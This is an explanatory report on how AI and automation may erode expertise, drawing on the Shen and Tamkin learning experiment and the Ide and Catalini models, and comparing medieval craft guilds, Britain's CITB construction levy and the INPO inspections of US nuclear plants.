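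AI is probably one reason junior hiring has slowed, since the slowdown is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks. The size of AI's contribution is unknown.

### What novices learn with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them do a job. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half, chosen at random, had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

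Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the unassisted group. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find out why code was wrong. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors that the unassisted group had to fix. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI.

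Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
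| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The people who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI, so an assistant need not prevent learning. But the groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. Telling others to do the same might not produce the same scores.

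Random assignment makes the overall difference more trustworthy, and a pilot with 20 people doing the same two tasks had found an even larger one. But the experiment tested people within minutes of finishing, so it did not measure what they would remember a month later. More than half the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so they were experienced people learning a new tool, not novices entering a profession. Shen and Tamkin did not test AI agents that do the work without a conversation, but they expect these to cause a larger loss because the user has even less reason to think about the problem.

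A control group without AI is also becoming difficult to arrange. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25 per cent did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings.

Lovett cites a related experiment by Wiles and colleagues, in which people did a skill-building task better with AI but kept no advantage once they lost access to it. This is a milder result than finding that people learned less with AI than they would have without it. Evidence from ordinary courses is harder to interpret. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compared students' marks on assignments where they could use AI with those in supervised exams where they could not. The assignment marks were much higher, but assignments and exams also differ in format,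 timing and stakes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI.

### How practising experts lose skill

Worry about experts losing their skills is much older than generative AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Failures tend to be the hardest moments to handle, and the operator now faces them with little recent practice. Automation therefore increases the need for skill while removing the work that maintains it. Bainbridge also saw that the operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

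Unused skills decline at different rates. Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled 53 studies of people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. After more than a year without practice, average performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower than at the end of training, so the typical person did worse than roughly nine in ten newly trained people. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

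These figures do not apply directly to radiologists or auditors, because someone who has done a job for twenty years has practised far more than someone fresh from a training course, and automation usually leaves people some of the work. More direct evidence comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI and pilots who rarely fly by hand. However, an expertise pool can probably recover more easily from skill loss among existing experts than from a failure to train new ones, because practice can restore lost skills.

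### Ide's model of who learns from whom

Economists have modelled what these changes would do over several generations. In Ide's model, growth could slow even though every novice still has a job, because automation pushes some novices towards weaker teachers.

People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A project needs one expert and a fixed amount of routine work, which novices and machines share. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Let *k* be the number of novices a project needs. Since there are as many novices as experts, only the best 1/*k* of experts can hire any, and the rest do not produce. The next generation consists of copies of those top experts, so average skill rises. Output eventually grows each generation by a factor of

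*k*^θ

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest.

Suppose machines take over some of the novices' tasks, so that *k* falls. In Ide's example, *k* falls from 1.7 to 1.2 and θ is 0.5. Ide chose these values for illustration, and they are not estimates.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novices per expert | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Share of experts who take novices | top 59% | top 83% |
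| Growth in output per generation | 30% | 10% |

Some novices now learn from experts who previously weren't good enough to hire anyone, so average skill rises more slowly. Output is at first 68 per cent higher than it would have been without the new machines, because the machines do the routine work better and more experts are producing. That advantage has gone by the third generation after the change, and from then on the economy is poorer than it would have been.

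A novice who foresaw that automation would reduce training with top experts would offer to pay one for a place. But novices have only their labour to offer, and those with the best experts already work for nothing. The experts therefore ignore the future income their teaching would have created. If society gives enough weight to later generations, automation makes it worse off overall.

The key assumption is that novices gain expertise only by working beside an expert, and that they reach that expert's level. Some evidence supports the idea that early placements matter. Ide cites research by Oyer which found that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards. Another study he cites found that young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.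 Neither study involves AI, and only anecdotes so far suggest that AI is pushing graduates towards weaker firms.

The result reverses if automation saves enough of the expert's time. With Ide's numbers, an expert who could run 42 per cent more projects would employ as many novices as before, and one who could run more than that would spread her skill faster than without automation. An increase that large is unlikely while the machines are only slightly better than novices, or while supervising the remaining novices takes up most of her day. Automation also does not harm learning if it removes only tasks that taught novices nothing, and technology that creates new work for novices speeds up growth.

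### Catalini's model of the capacity to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are concerned with how much practice people get rather than who teaches them. They treat human experience as a stock *S* that grows with study and practice and fades over time:

change in *S* = δ · *E*^γ · (*W* + σ*P*)^(1−γ) − *d* · *S*

*E* is time spent in education, *W* is routine work and *P* is simulated practice. The number σ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how realistic the simulation is, γ is the importance of theory relative to practice, *d* is the rate at which experience fades, and δ is a scaling constant.

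Because the formula multiplies education by practice, neither can fully replace the other. If firms automate all the routine work and nobody provides simulations, the first term is zero however long people study, and the stock of experience shrinks at the rate *d*. If education and practice matter equally, removing only three quarters of the practice eventually halves the stock.

The next step links experience to checking. In the model, the cost of verifying a piece of work is

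cost of checking = expert's pay × time until the result is known ÷ *S*

Checking work can take moments, as when a programmer learns that code will not compile, or years, as when an investor learns that a company was a bad bet. Experience makes checking less expensive because an expert can often foresee the outcome. If experience declines, checking becomes more expensive, and firms will check only work whose value justifies the expense. Meanwhile, cheaper computing keeps adding to the work that AI can do, so the amount of AI work that is too expensive to check grows. Firms may still profit from using AI for that work because others will bear much of the cost when it goes wrong.

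This step is uncertain because Catalini and colleagues also allow experts' pay to rise with their experience. If pay rises faster than experts' speed, a more experienced workforce makes checking more expensive, and losing some experience would not have the predicted effect on cost.

Experts may also hasten their own replacement. When a lawyer or engineer corrects an AI system's work, the correction can become training data that helps the system work without her next time. Experts as a group might gain by withholding corrections, but each can earn a fee by supplying them, and refusing achieves little if a competitor accepts. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, which is also the structure of the training problem among firms.

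Catalini and colleagues' key assumption is that checking requires experience gained by doing the work. Realistic simulation would reverse the result, since an hour of perfect simulation equals an hour of real work in their formula. AI could generate the practice cases, and they think this could be more efficient than ordinary training on the job. But somebody would have to pay for practice that produces nothing to sell, whereas routine work used to cover its own costs.

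Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because similar systems share the same blind spots. The size of this effect depends on how strongly the two systems' errors are correlated, which Catalini and colleagues assume in their model rather than measure. Human experience would matter less if the checking systems made different errors from the systems they check.

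If Catalini and colleagues' model is right, almost any arrangement that gives novices more practice will help, but if Ide's is right, paying firms to create junior posts could achieve little unless those posts place novices under good mentors.

### From individuals to whole professions

The gap between assisted performance and independent ability depends on how people work with the AI assistant. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants used AI and learned as much as people without it. Lovett's view that the gap is established is therefore slightly too strong. Lovett considers the depletion of a profession still a prediction.

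The prediction about professions depends on several steps that nobody has yet observed. The young people missing from exposed jobs would have become senior in the 2030s, and employment of today's experienced workers has not fallen behind. Hiring may recover before then, or the missing novices may learn the work elsewhere. If experts do become scarce, their pay should rise and encourage more people to train, but recruits would still need teachers and take years to become useful.

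Employment figures alone cannot show whether automation is weakening the supply of experts, because a profession could keep its numbers while its members became less able to work unaided. Researchers could test this better by giving each new cohort the same task without AI, after the same number of years in the profession, and recording who had trained them. A fall in scores from one cohort to the next would be the first direct sign that the supply of experts was shrinking.

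## Craft guilds and training levies as ways to pay for training novices

European craft guilds and British training levies both tried to stop employers from leaving the cost of training to one another. A guild kept an apprentice working for the master who taught him until his work had repaid that cost, which was possible only if the work was worth something. A levy charges employers across an industry and gives grants to those that train. It can therefore pay for training even when a novice's work is worth nothing, although it then has to raise more money.

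### The apprenticeship contract

A craft guild was an association of the masters who ran workshops in one trade, usually in a single town. By the thirteenth century, practising a craft in most European towns required a licence from the guild. Ogilvie's *The Economics of Guilds* (2014) describes the usual way to get one. A candidate first spent several years as an apprentice, working for one master for little or no pay. Many guilds then required some years as a journeyman, a trained worker hired by the day, who often had to move from town to town. Finally, the candidate might have to produce a "masterpiece", which the guild judged before letting him open his own workshop.

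An apprentice worked in exchange for his training. At first he spoiled materials and took up the master's time. Once he was useful, the master recovered these costs by paying him less than another workshop would have. But that was also when the apprentice had most reason to leave, because a rival who had spent nothing on his training could afford to offer him more.

Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping an apprentice costs a master 10 a year for seven years, and that teaching him costs another 10 a year for the first two. The apprentice's work is worth 5 a year during those two years and 17 a year afterwards.

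| | Master's result, years 1–2 | Master's result after year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice stays seven years | −30 | +35 | +5 |
| Apprentice leaves after year 4 | −30 | +14 | −16 |

A master would not take on an apprentice he expected to leave after four years. *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (Epstein, 1998) described how masters and guilds deterred apprentices from leaving. Masters demanded an entry fee, raised the apprentice's pay each year and promised him a payment at the end. They also had a father's legal powers over him. The guild could fine those who broke the rules, refuse them membership and organise a boycott. Since membership was compulsory, a runaway risked losing the right to practise the trade he had learned.

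Masters could cheat too, by using a boy as cheap labour and dismissing him before he had learned much. Guilds required masters to provide adequate training, and they found new masters for apprentices whose masters had died. But they never specified what a master should teach, because they couldn't observe the teaching in every workshop and could only judge the apprentice's skill afterwards.

### Epstein's defence of the guilds

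Economists since Adam Smith had mostly treated long apprenticeships as a way to keep competitors out. Epstein argued that the guild's main purpose was to share the costs and benefits of training among masters, and called guilds "cost sharing rather than price-fixing cartels". On this view, guilds made it difficult to poach trained workers, which solved the problem employers now face when they teach general skills.

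Epstein argued that guilds had to force craftsmen to join, which makes sense if members had to bear a cost from which outsiders also benefited. If guilds had instead existed to provide cheap credit or help in hard times, as historians have also suggested, they should have had too many applicants. He added that the earliest references to craft guilds always concern apprenticeship contracts, and that unfinished apprenticeships became more common in late eighteenth-century England as the guilds lost influence.

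Epstein also thought guilds were too weak to be effective monopolies. In Vienna in 1736, only 32 per cent of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild. The barrel-makers' guild in seventeenth-century London inspected no more than 30 workplaces every three months, when the city had nearly half a million inhabitants. He accepted that guilds sometimes restricted output and that this did harm, but he thought these restrictions were neither universal nor easy to enforce.

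This last argument is a problem for Epstein's own theory. If guilds could not make two thirds of Vienna's masters join, they probably could not have stopped all of those masters from hiring runaway apprentices. Epstein would presumably reply that informal apprenticeship rules also operated where guilds had no legal backing, which he documents. But that would make guilds less essential to training than he claimed.

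### Ogilvie's case against them

Ogilvie argues that guilds mainly enriched their members at the expense of customers and outsiders, and paid rulers a share of the profits to enforce their privileges. The prices people paid to join are her strongest evidence that the privileges were valuable. In the sixteenth century, the grocers' guild of Paris charged a journeyman about nine years' wages to become a master. Two centuries later, the Paris furriers charged even a master's son, who paid the lowest rate, more than nine years' wages.

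Guilds barred most people from applying. They usually excluded women, except for masters' widows, along with Jews, migrants, people born outside marriage and members of minority religions. In Paris and Florence, guild masters made up at most 5 per cent of inhabitants. When some Dutch towns forced guilds to ease entry in the 1750s, poorer people, especially women, joined in large numbers. After France abolished its guilds in 1791, tens of thousands of people applied to practise trades that had been closed to them.

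Her figures on training are the most direct evidence against Epstein. In two eighteenth-century French guilds, most new masters had never served a guild apprenticeship. If guilds existed to ensure training, they should have required it before admitting a master.

| How new masters entered | Paris goldsmiths | Rouen ribbon-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Bought or received a special privilege | One quarter | One third |
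| Masters' children who had not been apprenticed | One third | More than half |
| Served an apprenticeship | Less than half | Less than a tenth |

These figures do not prove that the others were untrained. Epstein notes that a master's son needed no formal contract, because his father could teach him at home and already had authority over him. A merchant in Thuringia complained in 1681 that weavers' sons admitted without a masterpiece "did not know how to do anything", but he was explaining why he bought from their rural competitors. Training at home is less likely to explain the admission of people who paid for privileges, and a guild that sold them admission was certifying a skill it had not checked.

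Ogilvie found that guilds also checked quality badly. Penalties were often too mild to deter members, and inspectors had little incentive to look beyond superficial features such as the size of a cloth, which any merchant could measure. A German inspector said in 1660 that anyone who complained about poor inspection "incurs great enmity". The inspectors were members judging their colleagues, as Ostrom's fourth principle recommends, but customers bore the loss from bad cloth, whereas a farmer who ignores water theft in a shared irrigation system loses some of his own water.

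Ogilvie and Epstein agree that guild inspections were weak. Epstein concludes that guilds could not have stifled new techniques by policing how members worked, while Ogilvie concludes that guilds could not guarantee good work. Both inferences are reasonable, but Ogilvie's matters more for a profession that wants its certificates to show who can catch errors.

She also compares places with and without guilds. Knitting, lace-making and the weaving of linen and worsted, a woollen cloth, had guilds in many parts of Germany, Austria, Italy and Spain but had none in many parts of England, Scotland, Switzerland and the Low Countries. The trades without guilds still found skilled workers. Yorkshire built Europe's most successful worsted industry in the eighteenth century by making cheap cloth that merchants inspected themselves, and the women who made Venetian lace had no guild but were famous for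 their fine work. In many crafts, families and masters signed private apprenticeship contracts, which courts enforced like any other contract.

### How many apprentices finished

Many apprentices in late seventeenth-century London left before the required seven years, though most would be expected to finish if guilds enforced contracts effectively. De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2018), in *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*, interpret these departures using research by the historian Patrick Wallis. About 5 per cent of apprenticeship contracts reached the Lord Mayor's Court, where apprentices could obtain a release fairly easily, and masters sued few of those who left. Of the apprentices who did not finish, 22 per cent moved to another master.

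Ogilvie counts high drop-out rates among the signs that guild training was poor. De la Croix and colleagues see them as a sign of a flexible market, since a boy who had already learned the trade had little reason to stay. Many English masters charged parents a lump sum, called a premium, at the start. In London, 74 per cent of engravers' apprentices paid one, compared with 17 per cent of blacksmiths' apprentices. The premium reduced the master's loss if the apprentice left early, so the master did not need a guild to hold the boy for the full term.

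Completion rates alone therefore cannot settle the dispute. They could be low because masters taught badly, because apprentices learned quickly or because nobody enforced the contract. Ogilvie's argument that guilds were unnecessary is stronger than Epstein's case for them, since the English and Dutch economies trained skilled workers while their guilds were weak. Epstein may still be right about earlier centuries and places where courts were less able to enforce a contract between strangers.

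### Families, clans, guilds and markets

De la Croix and colleagues ask what guilds replaced. Their model, like Epstein's, starts from the problem that a master can take an apprentice's money or labour and then not teach. Without some way to punish this, children learn only from their parents, because parents can trust no one else. In a clan, relatives punish a member who cheats, so children can safely learn from an uncle or cousin. A guild enforces contracts between unrelated people in the same trade, but it also limits the number of apprentices to keep prices up. In a market, courts enforce the contracts and nobody limits the number of apprentices.

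An apprentice with several teachers can adopt the best technique among them. The gain is small within a clan because the teachers all learned from the same elders and know much the same things. Unrelated masters are more likely to differ, so an apprentice learns more from a second one. In the guild and market cases, knowledge grows each generation by a factor of

*m* + *ν*

where *m* is the average number of masters who teach each apprentice and *ν* measures how good new ideas are. When children learn only from a parent, *m* is 1 and growth depends entirely on new ideas.

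De la Croix and colleagues chose plausible values for the model's parameters and calculated growth over a 25-year generation to see whether the effect could be large.

| Who organises training | Masters per apprentice | Productivity growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 1.00 | 0.29% |
| Clan | 1.06 | 0.30% |
| Guild | 1.06 | 2.14% |
| Market | 1.08 | 2.87% |

They set the cost of training so that apprentices in clans and guilds had the same number of masters. The sevenfold difference between those two rows therefore comes entirely from learning from unrelated people. This difference arises even though only about one apprentice in seventeen has a second master.

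De la Croix and colleagues use this to explain why Western Europe overtook China, where apprentices mostly trained within their lineage. In seventeenth-century London, relatives trained only between 7 and 28 per cent of apprentices. Travelling journeymen also carried techniques between workshops. The calculation shows that the explanation is possible, but there are no historical measurements of how many masters taught each apprentice. The model also assumes that guilds enforced training contracts, which Epstein and Ogilvie disagree about.

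It does suggest why both historians can find supporting cases. A guild helps to spread skill if the alternative is training within families or clans, but slows its spread if courts can already enforce contracts. Modern countries have such courts, so the argument for giving a profession a guild's powers is weaker now than it was in 1300. Even if a profession kept up its number of trainees, skill could still spread slowly, as it did among clans, if each firm taught its novices only its own methods.

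### Occupational licences

Guild membership was an early form of occupational licensing, in which the law forbids people to practise a trade without permission. Ogilvie points out that before the Industrial Revolution, all but the poorest occupations normally required a licence. The large number of jobs that need no licence is a newer development.

Ogilvie's evidence that licensing restricts entry is strong, because the effects appeared when rules changed. The Dutch and French cases involved large numbers of applicants, and in Brno the wool industry grew rapidly in the 1760s as soon as the weavers' guilds lost control over entry and technology. Her evidence on price is more indirect, with few direct measurements of how much more customers paid. Guilds set prices above the competitive level, and a Bohemian court fined three villagers in 1662 for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the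 guild.

She argues that a single high quality standard can harm buyers who would prefer something worse and cheaper. In 1661, a German guild refused to put its seal on Jacob Zeyher's cloth because it was terrible and he sold it for very little. Zeyher replied that his customers wanted it like that. This argument is weaker for surgery or auditing. Zeyher's customers could see and feel the cloth, but a patient usually cannot tell a bad surgeon from a good one until it is too late, and a bad audit may harm people other than the client.

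A licence that tested whether people could work without automated help might therefore protect the public. But the members who set the test would gain from making it unnecessarily hard, and those already in the trade might exempt themselves, as guild masters exempted their sons. The French admission figures suggest that a strict rule can have many exceptions, so it would help to look at who gets in without passing the test.

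### Britain's construction levy

A levy leaves workers free to change jobs and makes their employers share the cost of training. Britain's system began with the Industrial Training Act 1964, and the Construction Industry Training Board (CITB) still collects a levy in England, Scotland and Wales under its successor, the Industrial Training Act 1982. When Baroness Blake presented the latest levy to the House of Lords in March 2026, she argued that voluntary investment across the industry was unlikely because so many builders are self-employed or work through chains of subcontractors. Much of the available detail on how the scheme works comes from Hansard's record of the debate, *Industrial Training Levy (Construction Industry Training Board) Order 2026* (2026).

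Employers pay a levy of 0.35 per cent of what they spend on payroll staff and 1.25 per cent of what they pay subcontractors from whom they deduct tax, according to CITB's *Levy rates*. A firm that spends £1 million on staff and £400,000 on such subcontractors owes £3,500 for the staff and £5,000 for the subcontractors. A builder that replaces employees with these subcontractors therefore still owes the levy, at more than three times the rate.

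Firms with a total wage bill below £150,000 pay nothing, and those between £150,000 and £499,999 pay half. About 69 per cent of eligible employers are exempt and another 15 per cent get the reduction, so roughly one in six pays the full rate. All eligible employers can apply for support, even if they are exempt.

CITB expects to raise about £243 million a year from its levy. It returns part of this money as grants to firms that train, including for apprenticeships, qualifications and short courses. In the most recent year it paid out nearly £130 million in grants, including £60 million to small and very small firms, and supported more than 30,000 apprentices. A large firm that trains nobody still pays the levy but gets no training grant, so it can no longer leave the whole cost of training to others.

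### Who votes on it

The levy needs the industry's consent as well as Parliament's. A committee at CITB draws up proposals, usually every three years. CITB's *Levy Proposals 2026-29* lists aims that include encouraging employers to train their workers and treating all employers fairly. CITB then consults 14 trade federations and surveys employers that do not belong to one.

In 2025, more than 67 per cent of levy-paying employers supported the proposals. These firms paid almost 72 per cent of the levy, so larger payers were somewhat more favourable than smaller ones. Two federations, the National Federation of Builders and the Finishes and Interiors Sector, disagreed (CITB, *Consensus 2025*). Employees and apprentices do not vote, although the levy pays for their training.

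The rates have been stable, except that CITB halved them for a year during the pandemic. CITB's *Previous Levy Rates and Thresholds* shows that the threshold below which employers pay nothing has risen with wages, from £120,000 to £135,000 in the 2025 order. That order lasted only one year because the government was still considering a review of the training boards. The 2026 order raised the threshold to £150,000 and covers three years.

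The government is consulting the industry on whether to merge CITB with the separate board for engineering construction, which covers work such as building power stations. It has not committed to an outcome, and no change could take effect before April 2027. The Federation of Master Builders has rejected the idea, according to Scottish Construction Now's *Potential CITB and ECITB merger rejected by FMB*. CITB launched a faster apprenticeship programme in June 2026. The Construction Index's *CITB accelerates apprenticeships* (2026) links the programme to the government's target of 1.5 million new homes by 2029.

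### Whether the levy increases training

Mark Farmer led an independent review of the training boards in 2023. According to Blake's summary, he concluded that a statutory levy was still the most effective way to secure the investment in skills that construction needs. The opposition in the Lords also supported the levy. But the number of apprentices CITB supports doesn't measure how many were trained because of the levy. Some firms would have trained the same people without a grant, and for them the scheme only changes who pays.

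The levy is also small relative to the industry's training needs, at less than £125 a year for each of the more than 2 million people in the industry. Construction had 24,470 apprenticeships in 2024–25, while Blake estimated that it would need an additional 240,000 workers by 2029. The government is spending a further £625 million of public money on construction skills.

Baroness Bennett argued in the same debate that a training levy could deal with only part of the problem. Construction work is insecure and follows the economic cycle, and a levy that helps train people cannot keep them in practice if nobody is hiring. She recalled an insulation industry meeting in about 2011, after government funding had stopped, where firms said their most skilled people were leaving for other work and would probably not return.

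Most of the other boards were abolished in the early 1980s. Lord Jones, who voted against this as an opposition member of the Commons, recalled late-night votes to abolish "board after board" until only those for engineering and construction were left. Builders had told him they disliked having a levy imposed on them. He said that even large companies such as British Steel more or less gave up apprenticeships, and he traced Britain's present skills shortage to those decisions.

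Jones's account is a politician's memory of a fight he lost. Unemployment was also very high at the time, and companies that were shedding workers might have stopped taking apprentices even if their boards had survived. Comparing how training changed after abolition in the industries that lost their boards and in the two that kept them would give a better idea of what levies achieve. The episode does show how easily a levy can end when the government stops supporting it.

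### How they compare with Ostrom's principles

Guilds lasted for more than 500 years and had many of the features Ostrom found in long-lived commons. The construction levy has some of these features, but the state does much of the enforcement.

| Design principle | Craft guilds | Construction levy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Strict, and often excluded capable people | The law defines which employers are covered |
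| Benefits match contributions | Apprentices repaid training with work, but masters' relatives got in cheaply | Partly: firms that train get grants, and many small firms receive support without paying |
| Collective choice | Masters only, not apprentices or journeymen | Levy-paying employers, not workers |
| Monitoring | Fellow masters, who rarely looked closely | Every employer must report its wage bill, even if it owes nothing |
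| Graduated sanctions | Fines, then exclusion or boycott, but often too mild on quality | Mostly left to the law |
| Conflict resolution | Some guilds had courts, though many did not | Mostly left to the law |
| Right to organise | Charters from towns and rulers | An act of Parliament, with a new order for each levy period |
| Nested enterprises | Some alliances between towns | Trade federations within a national board |

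The guilds' long survival should make planners cautious about using the principles as a test of success. The principles describe what makes institutions last, and Ogilvie argues that guilds lasted because they served powerful people, regardless of how they affected everyone else. A profession could therefore satisfy most of the eight principles while keeping its members prosperous and the supply of experts too small.

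The levy is less exposed to this danger because paying it does not give a firm the right to exclude competitors. Its weakness is monitoring. CITB can check wage bills and count qualifications, but it cannot tell from these whether people can do the work unaided. If firms can earn a grant for enrolling someone on a course, some will choose the cheapest course that qualifies.

### When the novice's work loses its value

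In the invented guild example, a trained apprentice's work was worth 17 a year and his keep cost 10. If a machine reduced the value of that work to 9, the master would lose 1 in each of the last five years, on top of the 30 he lost at the start. A longer contract would increase the loss, and better enforcement would not help, because the master would lose money every year the trained apprentice stayed.

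De la Croix and colleagues have a formula for what happens next. The fee a master charges in a competitive market is

fee = cost of teaching one more apprentice − value of what he produces

so it rises by as much as his work loses value. Families that can pay the higher fee will do so. In early modern Europe, poor families had other options that relied on labour, such as the longer contracts some apprentices accepted in seventeenth-century Vienna. In Augsburg, boys whose parents could not afford the fee tended to end up with inferior masters. If labour can no longer make up the difference, training will increasingly go to the children of people with money.

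Another response by guilds was to keep out machines. Epstein, who defended guilds' record on innovation, still expected craftsmen to resist equipment that replaced skilled labour, because it reduced the value of skills they had spent years learning. In seventeenth-century London, richer weavers and merchants introduced ribbon looms up to eight times as productive as the hand loom, despite fierce opposition from small masters and journeymen. Many European governments blocked imports of cheap ribbons made on such looms. Such a ban preserves the work that novices learn from, but customers pay higher prices, and producers outside the guild's territory can keep using the machines.

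A levy can continue as long as training is worth more than it costs to the industry as a whole. In the earlier example, the cost of training *c* was 100, the industry's total benefit *B* was 160 and the number of firms *n* was 10. If *v* is the value of the novice's work, a firm needs a grant of at least

*c* − *v* − *B*/*n*

before it will train. When the novice's work was worth 90, the result is below zero and no grant is necessary. If AI reduces that value to 20, the grant has to be 64, and if it reduces it to nothing, 84. Even then the industry gains 60 from each novice, so a levy large enough to pay the grant is worth having.

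This situation has never arisen under the construction levy, since bricklaying and roofing are among the kinds of work that AI does least. The levy would also suit office professions poorly because it is a percentage of wages. A law firm that replaced its junior staff with software would pay less just as training became more expensive for everyone else. CITB already charges for subcontractors as well as employees. A profession could similarly charge for spending on AI, or base the levy on revenue, so that automating a job did not reduce a firm's contribution.

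The grant would also need conditions. Ide's model implies that it matters who teaches the novices, and a flat payment for each trainee gives firms no reason to assign their best people to teach. A levy scheme could pay more for supervised hours with a senior practitioner, or hold back part of the grant until the trainee had passed a test without using AI.

Kellogg Insight describes another option, in which trainees repay the firm by accepting lower pay for an extended period after they finish. They would then repay the firm from their work as experts, which may become more valuable, instead of their work as novices, which AI makes less valuable. But like the guild master, the firm has to worry that a trainee will leave once she is worth hiring, and modern employers have no guild to stop her from working for a rival. Kellogg Insight also mentions government grants and loans. A public loan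 would let trainees pay for their own training without tying them to one firm, but they would bear the risk that AI learns to do senior work too before they have repaid the loan.

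## Nuclear reactor operators and the industry's own inspections

American nuclear plants have two overlapping systems for keeping their operators competent. Plant owners inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private organisation they set up in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, licenses control-room operators and requires them to have worked recently and to take regular tests. Both systems involve watching people do the job, unlike Britain's construction levy, which relies on counting courses and qualifications.

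### Three Mile Island and a shared fate

In March 1979, several pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy 1945-1985* (1985), the operators saw that back-up pumps had started but did not notice that two closed valves were blocking the water. The reactor shut down automatically and its emergency cooling system came on. The operators then misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

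Operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had made much the same mistake eighteen months earlier, when a valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny called for better training, higher standards and more sharing of experience, and the utilities founded INPO the same year.

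The accident hurt every company that owned a reactor. American utilities ordered 237 nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978 and cancelled 97, losing billions of dollars, according to *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015). Many of the cancellations had other causes, since demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. But a second accident at any plant could have turned the public against every plant. Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, told a reporter in 2010 that "we sink or swim together" (Claims Journal).

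The main study of what followed is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*. Rees calls the arrangement "communitarian regulation", in which companies with a common fate develop a shared idea of proper conduct and put pressure on those that fall short. Rees carried out well over a hundred interviews and describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement afterwards, with INPO as a powerful force for change. The interviews are good evidence of how the pressure affected people, but they can't show how safe the plants would have become without INPO.

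In Ostrom's terms, the shared resource here is the public's willingness to tolerate nuclear power. A utility that neglects training keeps the savings while endangering every other owner's business. Unlike Hardin's herder, it also risks losing its own expensive reactor, so its private interest is closer to the industry's shared interest.

In a 2015 talk, Ellis, a former head of INPO, credited W. S. Lee of Duke Power with leading the effort to found INPO and said it involved an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. All 26 American nuclear utilities were members in 2015, and their dues paid for INPO.

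### How the inspections work

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Its team includes people on loan from other utilities, who know what good work looks like because they do the same job. The team compares the plant with written objectives that the industry helped write, an arrangement Ellis calls an "open book quiz". In notes from 1985, evaluators recorded what they saw, stated a finding and attached a recommendation. One evaluator recommended that managers spend more time watching the daily work and correcting it.

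About 13,000 experts had taken part in these reviews by 2010 (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, 2010), an average of roughly 400 a year. Visiting experts share their own knowledge and take better methods home. The utility that sends them loses some of their working hours, but they return having seen how another plant is run.

At the end of a visit, the team presents its results to the utility's chief executive in person. INPO also gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. Chief executives must later attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations. Anyone whose plant has done badly must explain to the others what went wrong and how the company will fix it. Morris said this made him pay more attention to his company's two reactors in Michigan than to two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

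INPO has no power to fine companies, but a bad grade can still cost them money because the grades also affect the price of insurance. Utilities insure their plants through a collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), so a large loss at one plant costs the others money too. In the 1980s, NEIL required at least one utility, as a condition of cover, to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation report.

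INPO's other main task is to accredit the utilities' training programmes. The NRC accepts this accreditation, so it has less checking to do itself. Each utility pays for its own training but faces less danger from poaching than a construction firm does. *Conditions of licenses*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), limits an operator's licence to one facility and to specified controls. A utility that hires an operator from elsewhere gains useful experience but must still prepare that person for a new licence.

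### Peach Bottom, 1984–1988

When a utility ignored its advice, INPO could write to the utility's board, as it did over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. On 11 January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the board of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, a 12-page letter listing more than three years of warnings. The company's chief operating officer forwarded the letter to the NRC with a reply (Austin, 1988).

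| Date | Event | Who INPO told or involved |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Inspectors found declining performance and managers unwilling to correct staff | Chief executive and chief operating officer |
| December 1985 – January 1986 | An early re-inspection led to a grade of 5, and Pate wrote that standards were "unacceptably low" | The same two executives |
| April – May 1986 | INPO made a follow-up visit, and Pate met the executives about a control-rod error | The same two executives |
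| October – November 1986 | The grade rose to 4 after some improvement | Chief executive |
| March 1987 | The NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on shift | |
| April 1987 | INPO formed a five-member panel to advise on recovery, at the chief executive's request | People from the wider industry |
| August 1987 | Pate said the company's basic approach had not changed | A committee of the board |
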